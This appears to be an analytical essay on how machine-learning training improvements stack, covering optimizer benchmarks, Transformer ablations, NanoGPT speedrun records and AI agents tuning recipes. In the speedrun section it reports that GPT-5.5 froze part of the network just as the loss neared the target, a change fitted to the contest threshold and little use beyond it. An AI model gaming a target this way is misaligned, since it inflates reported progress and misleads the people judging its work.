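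The benefit of Hyperball varies between setups. In a public contest that fixes a small model and its data, the AdamW entry took 5,625 steps to reach a loss of about 3.28. Replacing weight decay with Hyperball cut this to 4,875 steps, and replacing AdamW with Muon cut it to 3,325. Using both also took 3,325 steps, with a loss only 0.001 lower than with Muon alone. Since Hyperball added almost nothing to Muon here, a test on the small model alone would have given little reason to keep it, even though it more than doubled Muon's advantage on the larger model.

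The batch size also affects which optimizer performs best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two other methods, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the two studies to batch size. The 2025 benchmark did its most thorough tuning with at most 0.1 million tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and AdEMAMix and Mars are designed to average out that noise, so they help less when batches are large.

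All these speedups are measured in tokens, steps or operations, and the results can differ when measured in running time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison at equal data on two language models and two image classifiers. In running time, it still led on the classifiers, but AdamW led on the language models. Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time in the version tested. Wen and colleagues cite work that cut this kind of overhead to under 10%, so better software might reverse the result on language models.

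### Taking a modern Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how a whole generation of changes combines, which none of the studies above did. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler alternative, and retuned the learning rate each time. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

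| Modern part | Alternative | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block of calculations | Normalization after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW | SGD, which follows the gradient more directly | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU | GeLU, a layer without a gate | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09x |
| Cosine learning rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05x |

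To test how these gains combine, they built a "Retro" Transformer that kept AdamW but used older versions of four components: the activation function, the normalization (both its type and its position), the position encoding and the learning rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted efficiency advantage of 3.55x for the modern version, but the measured advantage was only 1.33x.

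They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The predicted gain was 21.7x, and the measured gain was 7.9x.

| Modern Transformer compared with | Predicted | Measured | Predicted ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro Transformer | 3.55x | 1.33x | 2.7 |
| LSTM | 21.7x | 7.9x | 2.7 |

The two gaps are almost the same because the LSTM prediction includes the four-part prediction. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives 6.1x for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 gives 5.9x. Nearly all of the LSTM gap is therefore the Retro gap counted again, so the experiment offers only one piece of evidence about interactions.

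Gundlach and colleagues call the gains sub-multiplicative and conclude that multiplying ablation results overstates combined progress. That is right for leave-one-out multipliers, which are measured by removing one part at a time. But the product of these multipliers exceeds the joint gain when the parts depend on one another, so the result doesn't mean that the gains overlap when a builder adds the parts to an old model. The researchers' own explanation fits this reading. They compare the experiment to putting the engine of a Model T, an early mass-produced Ford, into a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in the Model T because nothing around it was built to match, and the test would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

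If the parts interacted only in pairs, the joint gain would lie halfway between the leave-one-out and add-one products on a logarithmic scale. The add-one product would then be 1.33² ÷ 3.55, or about 0.5x, which means that the effects of adding each of the four modern parts on its own to the Retro Transformer would multiply to a doubling of the compute it needs. That is hard to believe, because SwiGLU and RMSNorm both improved the older baseline of Narang and colleagues.

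How the joint gain was calculated may explain part of this. Gundlach and colleagues took the 1.33x from curves fitted to models of many sizes. In a footnote, they report that individual training runs give 2.7x for the Retro Transformer and 5.9x for the LSTM. The separate multipliers came from individual runs of one small model, so 2.7x seems fairer to compare with 3.55x. The 1.33x also depends on extending the curves below the range of the data, because they were fitted only to results from 10^16 FLOPs upward and a Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15.

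If the joint gain is 2.7x, the prediction is too high by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7. The implied add-one product is then about 2.1x, which is much more plausible and would mean that the four parts are mildly complementary. Adding each part separately to the Retro Transformer would test this directly and require only four more recipes, at a size that trains quickly.

### Gains that grow with compute

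The experiments at a loss of 5.3 leave most of the historical progress unexplained. An earlier estimate put the total gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000x. Gundlach and colleagues could find less than 100x at small scale, even after adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts. They suspected that some changes are worth much more in large runs, so they trained each type of network at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted

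L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

This is the loss curve from the first section, with an estimated floor of 1.9 and the exponent written as α.

| Network | Exponent α |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

A larger exponent means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. If two networks had the same exponent, the better one would save the same factor of compute at every scale. If the exponents differ, the factor changes. Suppose the older network has exponent a and the newer one has exponent b. The newer network matches the older one's loss with compute C/f, and setting the two losses equal gives

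f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, 1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28, so the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows by a factor of 1.9 each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. In the experiments, this advantage grew from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4.

The modern and Retro Transformers have almost the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from one to the other as constant. The difference of 0.004 between the exponents would double that gain if compute rose ten-million-fold, but this is minor compared with the change in the LSTM's case.

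The other scale-dependent gain in their account comes from dividing a training budget differently between model size and data, without any new component. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger model. In 2022, the Chinchilla study from DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and data about equally. The two rules give similar models at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, so the choice between them matters little there, but they diverge at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which the advantage of Chinchilla's rule is about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOPs and 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. They calculated this gain from published scaling curves rather than measuring it, and it is unclear how many developers followed either rule.

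Extending all the curves to 2023 gives the following account.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else in the account | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the total, calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The last row before the total combines a 2x gain for mixture of experts, taken from earlier studies, with the 1.33x gain measured for the four modern parts. If those four parts gave the full 3.55x, the two scale-dependent changes would still make up 79%, so the dispute over how the small gains combine hardly affects the conclusion.

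The extrapolation matters far more. At the scale of the experiments, replacing the LSTM with the Retro Transformer gave a gain of about 6x, and the rest of the 352x gain comes from extending the curves to much larger training runs. To test how much the total depends on the slopes of these curves, Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x when they held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, and from 17x to 2.16 million x when they held no measured point fixed. The two changes accounted for more than half of the total on a log scale in every case, so the direction of the result is much more secure than its size.

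There is also little published research on how best to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each size but couldn't search all the other settings, and they acknowledge that better choices might narrow the gap. They used passages of only 128 tokens for all the networks, and they expect the value of rotary encoding to depend on that length.

Their 2x for mixture of experts may be too low, because this gain also seems to grow with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compared mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones across more than 300 training runs. The advantage rose as a power of the compute budget and also depended on the share of parameters used for each token. The fitted rule predicted an advantage of over 7x for a 17.5-billion-parameter model, and training that model confirmed the prediction.

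*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, adds a second estimate of 20x at 10^20 FLOPs. This is nearly three times the 7x that it quotes from *Towards Greater Leverage* for a budget a hundred times larger, 10^22 FLOPs. Both studies find that the gain grows with compute, but they differ on its size. Replacing the 2x in the 2023 account with 7x would raise the total to about 12,000x and the scale-dependent share to 97%, provided the gains still multiply.

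Some gains instead shrink as compute increases. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped small training runs, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. Patel and Han suspected that this pattern might reduce their 12x gain from better data.

Multiplying published gains is risky even when the changes don't interact, because the size of a gain can depend on scale. A 2x gain measured at 10^18 FLOPs and a 3x gain measured at 10^22 don't imply a 6x gain at either scale. The multipliers all have to apply to the same training budget.

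The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing budget. The model's efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, if the gain from mixture of experts is fixed at 2x. The developer has discovered nothing new. Efficiency relative to the LSTM rises only because switching from LSTMs to Transformers brings a larger gain in larger training runs.

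### A recipe for scarce text

Most of these gains were found one at a time and combined later. *Pre-training under infinite compute* deliberately combines three methods to get the most out of a fixed amount of text. It assumes that developers will have plenty of compute but too little new text, and it limits most of its models to 200 million training tokens, which can be reused.

With the model size and the number of passes through the data tuned, the standard recipe reached a best loss of 3.75. Larger models and more passes then raised the loss because the models memorized the text. Stronger weight decay prevented this, and its best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual 0.1. With weight decay, learning rate and passes tuned together, the loss kept falling as models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43.

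The next method is ensembling, which trains several models with different seeds and averages their predictions. Three regularized models of 300 million parameters each, used together, reached a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Increasing both the number and size of the models lowers the estimated limit to 3.17.

| Recipe | Best loss | Data efficiency, estimated limit | Data efficiency, best models trained |
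|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1x | 1x |
| Tuned regularization | 3.43 | 2.29x | 2.09x |
| Regularization and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17x | 3.75x |

Data efficiency is how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The figures in the last column are more reliable because they don't depend on extrapolating curves to infinitely large models. By those figures, ensembling multiplies the data efficiency achieved with regularization by about 1.8.

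This is a ladder, so it shows what ensembling adds to a regularized recipe but not what it would add to the standard one. The experiments do show that the two methods affect each other's best settings. A model used alone needs strong weight decay to keep it from memorizing. Members of a large ensemble did better with half as much weight decay and twice as many passes through the text, possibly because models that overfit in different ways learn different things from it. A single 300-million-parameter model reaches a loss of 3.57. An unlimited ensemble of these models had an estimated loss of 3.34 with settings chosen for a single model and 3.27 after retuning, so retuning accounted for almost a quarter of the gain from ensembling.

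An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every token. The third method, distillation, avoids most of this computation. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models reached a loss of 3.32. The researchers had the ensemble generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. This model reached 3.36, which keeps 83% of the ensemble's improvement and takes an eighth of the compute to run. Distilling just one model into a new one of the same size also lowered the loss, to about 3.43.

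These gains reduce the amount of text needed for training, not the amount of compute. The best ensemble consisted of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, trained with many passes over an amount of text that would normally suit a model of about 10 million parameters. The same recipe could look worse than the baseline if measured by compute. It suits a developer who has run out of good text, but not one with plenty of text and little compute.

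The researchers also tried the approach on an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained further on mathematical text. The table shows the average score on three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Tokens of new text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3% |
| Original settings | 4 billion | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 4 billion | 35.8% |
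| The same, with eight models | 4 billion | 40.6% |
| Original settings | 73 billion | 39.2% |

The eight models together beat a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, which the researchers count as a 17.5x gain in data efficiency. Part of that gain comes from better settings, because the run on 73 billion tokens used the original ones. Smaller batches alone added 3.9 points to the run on 4 billion tokens, and they might have improved the full run too. Stronger weight decay helped a lot when training from scratch but didn't help here, and the researchers left it out.

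## Speedruns, where people and AI agents stack many small changes

The contest in which Hyperball added almost nothing to Muon is one track of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model to a fixed loss. Entrants start from the current record's code and try to beat it, and dozens of people have built a long series of records this way. A change sets a record only if it helps when added to everything already in the recipe.

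### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

In the main track of *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants train a model on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on held-out web text is 3.28 or lower. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had reached that loss when he reproduced the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Entrants can't change the text, but they can change the architecture, optimizer, schedule, number format and software. Because the loss varies between runs, they must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that their average loss meets the target.

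Karpathy's version took 45 minutes. The table lists some of the larger steps that followed.

| Record | Main change | Minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (June 2024) | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding of word positions | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43x |
| 3 (October 2024) | Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26x |
| 5 (October 2024) | Four changes, including QK-Norm and a new activation function | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47x |
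| 9 (November 2024) | Skip connections and two smaller changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32x |
| 12 (November 2024) | New attention software that handles much longer passages | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43x |
| 13 (November 2024) | Attention windows that widen during training | 5.03 → 4.66 | 1.08x |
| 19 (January 2025) | 8-bit numbers in the output layer and two smaller changes | 3.4 → 3.14 | 1.08x |

Skip connections carry values from the input and early layers directly to later ones. An attention window limits how far back in the text a layer can attend, which saves computation early in training, when distant words don't yet help the model much.

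By February 2025, the record was about 3 minutes, and training took 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. That is 15 times less time and 13.7 times fewer tokens. The time per token fell by only 9%, so nearly all of the speedup came from learning more from each token.

The record then stayed near 3 minutes until July, but over the next three months it fell by another 20%, to 2 minutes 20 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind this drop and roughly estimates that each saved between 0.5 and 4 seconds. The ten changes to the model and its training saved 19 seconds, and the other six, to the software, saved 9. One of the largest savings came from updating the model's input and output layers only every other step.

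In May 2026, three Yale students lowered the time to 81.2 seconds. By June, the record was 79.7 seconds, and Wang (2026) reports that the AI company Recursive lowered it to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times faster than the original.

### Where the speedup came from

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sorted the first 77 records by where each idea came from and how obvious it was, with help from an AI coding agent. These records, set from May 2024 to March 2026, gave a combined speedup of 31x. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library gave 6.7x, and ideas adapted from earlier work gave 3.0x. Ideas invented during the speedrun gave only 1.6x, although they made up a third of the records after the first 20.

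Shallow and moderately difficult ideas contributed about 21x of the 31x. If the factors multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only about 1.5x. The deep ideas include Muon, which developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 have since adopted.

This way of assigning credit probably undervalues Muon. Record 3, which introduced it, was 1.26x faster than the previous record. Record 4 improved Muon for another 1.12x, and record 6 divided its calculations among the GPUs for 1.16x. The three speedups multiply to 1.63x, and the last two changes would not have helped without the first. In the last section's direct comparison on the optimizer track, AdamW needed 1.69 times as many steps as Muon.

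The early records in the race mostly caught up with research published since GPT-2 came out in 2019, so the race's pace overstates yearly progress in training efficiency. The 31x speedup took 22 months, which is about 6.5x a year, but spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, it is about 1.6x a year. METR cites analyses by Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill that both put the yearly gain in efficiency since 2019 at 1.6x to 1.7x, measured in operations.

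The combined recipe has also worked on somewhat larger models. Entrants on a second track, with a model of 350 million parameters, have made similar gains, mostly by carrying over the small model's improvements all at once. In October 2024, Jordan scaled the recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a commonsense test for $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, or 2.5 times as much. The speedup on the small model at the time was between 3.4x and 3.8x. The two comparisons use different targets, but they suggest that much of the gain carried over to a model twelve times as large. Jordan doubts that every part of the recipe will scale, and says the cap on the model's output scores probably won't.

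### Smaller steps, but not necessarily more overlap

The improvements from one record to the next have become much smaller. In a later analysis of 82 records, METR (2026) found that no record after the nineteenth cut the time by more than 8%. The average cut, calculated from the totals, was 14% per record for records 2 to 19 and 1.3% for the 63 records after that.

Overlap between changes could explain this, but so could the shrinking supply of ready-made ideas. Early entrants could borrow techniques that others had spent years developing, while later ones had to invent more of their own. METR estimates that an invented change takes about eight times as much work per 1% of speedup as a borrowed one.

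The work needed for each 1% speedup has been stable since the nineteenth record. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their records took 142 hours in total, for a combined speedup of 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, and raised its estimates by 58% because it had underestimated the hours the contributors reported. The adjusted estimates average about 16 hours per 1% speedup, with no upward trend as the record time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

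If the improvements were becoming more redundant with one another, each further 1% should take more work to find. But contributors may have offset this by getting better at searching. Those interviewed said their tools and intuition had improved while good ideas had become scarcer. The estimates of hours are also rough, and METR doubts that the hours per 1% would stay constant over a wider range.

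A direct test would add some of the late changes to an early recipe and see whether they help more there. The records alone aren't enough to tell, because each late change was timed only against the record before it, and the sequence also mixes software upgrades, architecture changes and tuning. flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* therefore rearranges the components to build stronger plain baselines.

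### What a record history leaves out

Failed attempts are the most obvious omission. Both contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only one succeeded, a change that links attention heads in pairs and gave a 3.1% speedup.

djdumpling, one of the Yale students, describes a couple of dozen attempts before the 81.2-second record, most of which made the recipe worse. Some duplicated what was already there. The students gave each attention head an adjustable scale, for example, but within 200 steps training had pushed every scale back to about 1, because the recipe already controlled it in other ways. New optimizers such as AdEMAMix rely on averages that build up slowly, and a run of about 1,500 steps was too short for them. New learning-rate schedules did no better than the existing one, which other contributors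 had carefully tuned by hand.

The change that worked was exclusive self-attention, which removes from an attention layer's output the part that only repeats information about the current token. Applied at full strength in three layers, it left the loss just above the target. The students then let each head learn how strongly to apply it and extended it to six layers. This lowered the loss to about 3.275, so they could train for 30 fewer steps. The table gives averages over ten runs on the students' own machine.

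| Recipe | Steps | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.2794 |
| Fewer steps | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.2832 (misses the target) |
| Fewer steps and exclusive self-attention | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.2787 |

Cutting the steps saved 1.64 seconds and the extra calculations added 1.09 seconds, for a net gain of 0.55 seconds. Neither change could have set a record alone. Fewer steps would have missed the target, and the new attention without fewer steps would have taken longer than the old recipe. The changes seem useless separately, although their effects on the loss may simply add. This can happen in a contest with a fixed target, because a lower loss is rewarded only when someone uses it to shorten training.

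djdumpling concludes that adding a part is easier than replacing one. A replacement has to beat a component that people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing. If so, speedruns favor recipes that keep growing, and a failed replacement may only show that nobody tuned it.

Some records removed parts. Record 17 dropped an attention layer, and a later one dropped the first feedforward layer after a test showed that it mattered least of the feedforward layers. But the rules don't require leave-one-out tests, so other parts may have stopped helping without anyone noticing. In one case, the compiled code had ignored a setting for the attention window for months. METR credits an AI system called Station with finding this bug.

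A record history also doesn't show how closely the recipe fits one target. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the record of March 2026. One of them, GPT-5.5, froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time in reaching the target loss of 3.28 but is little use to anyone who wants a loss of 3.27. The speedrun's maintainer said he would reject the change as too brittle, though he thought the general idea of freezing parts late in training was reasonable.

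The same experiment shows how noise can inflate the gains measured in a ladder. The main changes that Opus 4.8 kept had estimated gains totaling about 2%, and GPT-5.5's totaled about 1.6%. When METR timed the final recipes again, the gains were only about 1.5% and 1%. The steps of a ladder have to add up to its total, so overlap can't explain the shortfall. The agents kept whatever scored best, and some of those scores were high by chance. For two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the whole improvement disappeared.

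### Karpathy's twenty additive changes

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that lets an AI agent improve a training recipe without supervision. According to VentureBeat, the agent edits the training code, runs a short experiment and checks the loss on held-out text. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

Karpathy ran the agent for two days on nanochat, his project for training small language models. It tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model and kept about 20. He then added all of those to a larger model, which had 24 layers according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

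This is the time eight H100s need to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. It excludes evaluation, according to a guide to nanochat hosted by Mintlify.

The 20 changes together give a speedup of 1.12x. If they contributed equally and their gains multiply, each is worth

(2.02 / 1.80)^(1/20) = 1.0058

or about 0.6%. That is roughly 40 seconds of a two-hour run.

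In Karpathy's experiment, the agent tested each change on top of those it had already kept, so each change it kept lowered the loss when it was added, though some of those drops may have been luck. A later test showed that the whole set also helps a model with twice as many layers. These results don't fully support Karpathy's description of the improvements as additive, or VentureBeat's statement that they transferred perfectly to larger models.

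Neither result shows that the combined gain equals the sum of the separate ones. If each change gave a 1.2% speedup when added alone to the original recipe, twenty independent changes would multiply to 27%, and the measured 12% would mean that they overlap heavily. If each gave only 0.3% alone, the same 12% would mean that they reinforce each other. To find out, Karpathy would need to add each change separately to the original recipe and time it on the larger model. The total also doesn't show that every change transferred to the larger model, since a few of them could have produced the whole gain.

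A search that tests one change at a time also selects for changes that stack easily. The agent discarded about 680 attempts, and some might have helped once other changes were in place. This kind of search will rarely find two changes that hurt separately but help together, because the agent rejects the first before trying the second with it.

Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and a second round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. The agent added two architecture changes from the speedrun. One mixes a little of the previous token into each token, and the other lets the model, just before it makes a prediction, subtract what its early layers contributed. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as writing in January that many of nanochat's earlier improvements also came from the speedrun. Nanochat has its own code and target, so these changes work outside the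 recipe in which people developed them.

### Agents that add more than they remove

Companies had already used AI systems to set a few NanoGPT records. Among these systems, Locus improved the record by 0.9%, Hiverge by 1.3% and Aster by 1.6%, according to *Aster* (2026). But we can't tell from the records how many attempts failed first or how much people guided the search.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a much more detailed account. The company let two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, work for two weeks on the optimizer track, where the aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The agents could change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting parameters and some other settings. They did about 10,000 training runs, which used about 14,000 GPU-hours.

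When Claude and Codex began, the best public record was 3,225 steps, according to the project's repository, *experiments autonomous speedrunning*. People lowered it to 2,990 while the agents were working. Claude eventually reached 2,930 steps and Codex reached 2,950.

Both agents relied heavily on human ideas. They were good at tuning settings and stacking known methods, but not at finding new ones. Claude's final recipe, for instance, uses Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that Claude found in a contributor's public code. In one session, Prime Intellect allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

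Prime Intellect reports that the agents also kept adding components, rarely tried removing old ones, and had little sense of how components interact. The company therefore ran leave-one-out tests on the main recipes. For Claude's last recipe, it also let the model retune some settings as components were removed. This saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude's 60-step lead over the human record, because some components had been doing harm. Pruning took only about 5% of all runs. It isn't clear how much of the saving came from removing components and how much from retuning.

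A method's presence in a final recipe is weak evidence of its value. Codex's final recipe includes Soft-Muon and a light version of NorMuon, two more variants of Muon, while Claude's uses neither and needs 20 fewer steps. The recipes also differ in many settings, so the two methods may still help in Codex's recipe, but a recipe can clearly do as well without them.

When the agents tested a new optimizer, they sometimes tuned the settings specific to it before basic ones such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect suspects that this led them to drop promising methods too early, and gives the optimizer SOAP as an example from the first session. Both final recipes use SOAP for part of the network.

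### Agents that prune

Newer models were better at stacking changes. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models on the same track, this time without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reduced that to 2,726 steps, but by then people had submitted an entry that needed 2,600.

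Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect attributes much of the difference between them to how they treated the interactions:

- The strongest models tested the parts of the recipe again after each addition and dropped those that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new way of normalizing the updates had made them useless.
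- They retried ideas that had failed in an earlier version of the recipe. Opus 5 went back to a setting of the Adam optimizer and got a new record from it.
- When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were worse separately but better together.

Weaker models often dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or treated a failure caused by a bug in their own code as evidence against the idea. They also discarded gains too small to set a record alone, though several combined might have set one.

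Many of the agents also found that they could measure small gains with fewer runs by comparing recipes on the same seed. Rerunning a recipe with the same seed changes the loss much less than switching to another seed, so sharing a seed removes much of the noise from the comparison. The same method should help researchers measure interactions, which usually take about four times as many runs in total to measure as simple gains of the same size.

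These habits went along with better results, but the experiment doesn't prove that the habits caused them. The stronger models may also have written better code or chosen better experiments. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so individual results are also noisy. A fairer test would instruct one model to prune after every addition in half of its runs, then compare those runs with the other half.

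### A speedrun with ablations

*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) started a similar race for models that work with tables. Such a model trains on many synthetic tables and can then fill in a missing column in a new table, such as which of a bank's customers will leave. The target is to match a random forest, a standard older method, on 38 real datasets. Eight improvements cut the training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92 on one GPU, an 81x speedup.

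The largest step, from 54.41 to 10.10 minutes, combined several changes. Öztürk and colleagues tested most of them individually, adding each to the old recipe and removing each from the new one. The table shows the speedups calculated from their times.

| Change | Added alone | Removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ten times higher | 1.73x | 3.23x |
| Faster attention code | 1.40x | 2.21x |
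| Wider network with fewer attention heads | 1.19x | 1.53x |
| Less precise matrix multiplication | 1.21x | 0.94x |
| Shorter number format in evaluation | 1.11x | 0.88x |
| Shorter number format in training | 1.10x | 1.04x |
| All six multiplied | 4.2x | 9.4x |

The measured speedup was 5.4x, more than the add-one product and less than the leave-one-out product. Complementary changes produce this pattern. The higher learning rate, for example, helped almost twice as much in the full recipe as in the old one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the step also moved the normalization layers, a change the ablations don't list separately. That change could account for some of the extra speedup, especially if it made the higher learning rate safer.

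Two of the changes saved time in the old recipe but seemed to slow the new one. Training took 10.10 minutes with the full recipe, 9.49 without the first change, and 8.87 without the second. Each figure is the median of only five runs, and the time for the full recipe had a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, so neither change is clearly harmful. The record history lists both as part of a fivefold speedup, but there is no good evidence that either contributed to it.

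A later record combined RMSNorm with "thinking rows", extra learned rows that the model attaches to every table and can use while it works.

| Recipe | Median time | Synthetic tables used |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 7.57 min | 11,200 |
| Previous record, run again later | 6.06 min | 11,008 |
| With RMSNorm | 6.32 min | 11,264 |
| With thinking rows | 4.22 min | 10,304 |
| With both | 3.88 min | 9,664 |

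Compared with the previous record's official time of 7.57 minutes, the two changes separately give speedups of 1.20x and 1.79x, which multiply to 2.15x. Together they give 1.95x, so they seem to overlap. Compared with the later time of 6.06 minutes, RMSNorm alone slows training slightly, and the separate effects multiply to 1.38x. Together the changes give 1.56x, so they seem complementary. Both times come from the same code, and Öztürk and colleagues attribute the difference between them to noise from the computing cluster.

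The number of synthetic tables doesn't depend on how fast the machine is. By this measure, the pair is mildly complementary with either baseline. It reduces the number of tables by a factor of 1.16 or 1.14, compared with the 1.08 or 1.04 expected from the separate effects. But this measure doesn't count any time saved on each table, which is how RMSNorm was most likely to help.

Like the NanoGPT recipe, the final tabular recipe also improves results beyond its target. After about 71 minutes of training, it scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the baseline was still at 0.807, about the same as the random forest.

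Öztürk and colleagues found the last record by running autoresearch with some human guidance. It combined nine changes: seven new settings, weight decay in Muon and a different way of reading out the model's answer. Together they cut the training time from 2.15 minutes to 0.92. Öztürk and colleagues don't claim that every change helps, and they leave the full leave-one-out test, which would revert each change separately, to future work. At a minute or two per run, that test would take less than a day on one GPU, even with 31 runs for each reverted change, the number they used for the record.

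## Whether stackable gains imply steady AI progress

Karpathy's agent sped up nanochat with about 20 small changes, and entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun have been lowering the record since 2024. Results like these suggest an argument that AI will go on improving steadily even without another breakthrough:

1. Many small improvements to training exist.
2. Researchers can find each one by testing it on the current best recipe.
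3. Each gain survives when researchers add more changes later.
4. Gains on small models carry over to large ones.
5. Researchers find new improvements fast enough to replace those they have used up.

### What the small improvements are worth

The speedrun has produced more than 80 records, so small improvements exist. People disagree about how much they add up to in large models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate excludes the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and data.

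Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he asked readers for corrections. One reader objected that he relied on a study by Gundlach and colleagues that tested only a handful of components. The reader listed 15 techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the study had left out. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the study covered only 2012 to mid-2023. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x after comments from readers.

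As a check, Byrnes looked at the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell about 600-fold between 2019 and an early version of nanochat. He suggests this rough split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8x |
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Changes to the learning algorithm | 5x |
| Faster code and similar optimizations | 2.5x |

The last two rows, which cover most of what speedrunners work on, together give 12.5x, or about 40% of the total on a logarithmic scale. These factors are guesses that fit the total, not measurements. Still, small improvements could support steady progress, since even 30% a year would compound to about 14x in a decade. That is much slower than the 3x or 4x a year that people in the field often quote.

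### Searching through combinations

Suppose a researcher has 20 candidate changes. If the changes don't interact, the researcher can add each one to the baseline separately and keep those that help, which takes about 20 tests. If any change can alter the effect of any others, the researcher has to test all 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations to be sure of finding the best one. At 77 seconds per run, about the time of the latest NanoGPT record, running each combination once would take about two and a half years.

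The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model covers the cases in between. A recipe has N parts, each of which is on or off, and K is the number of other parts that affect each part's value. The score of a recipe g is the average of these values:

F(g) = (1/N) · Σ f_i(g_i and the states of K other parts)

Here g_i is the state of part i, and each possible value of f_i is drawn at random. A simple search changes one part at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. It stops at a local peak, a recipe that no single change improves.

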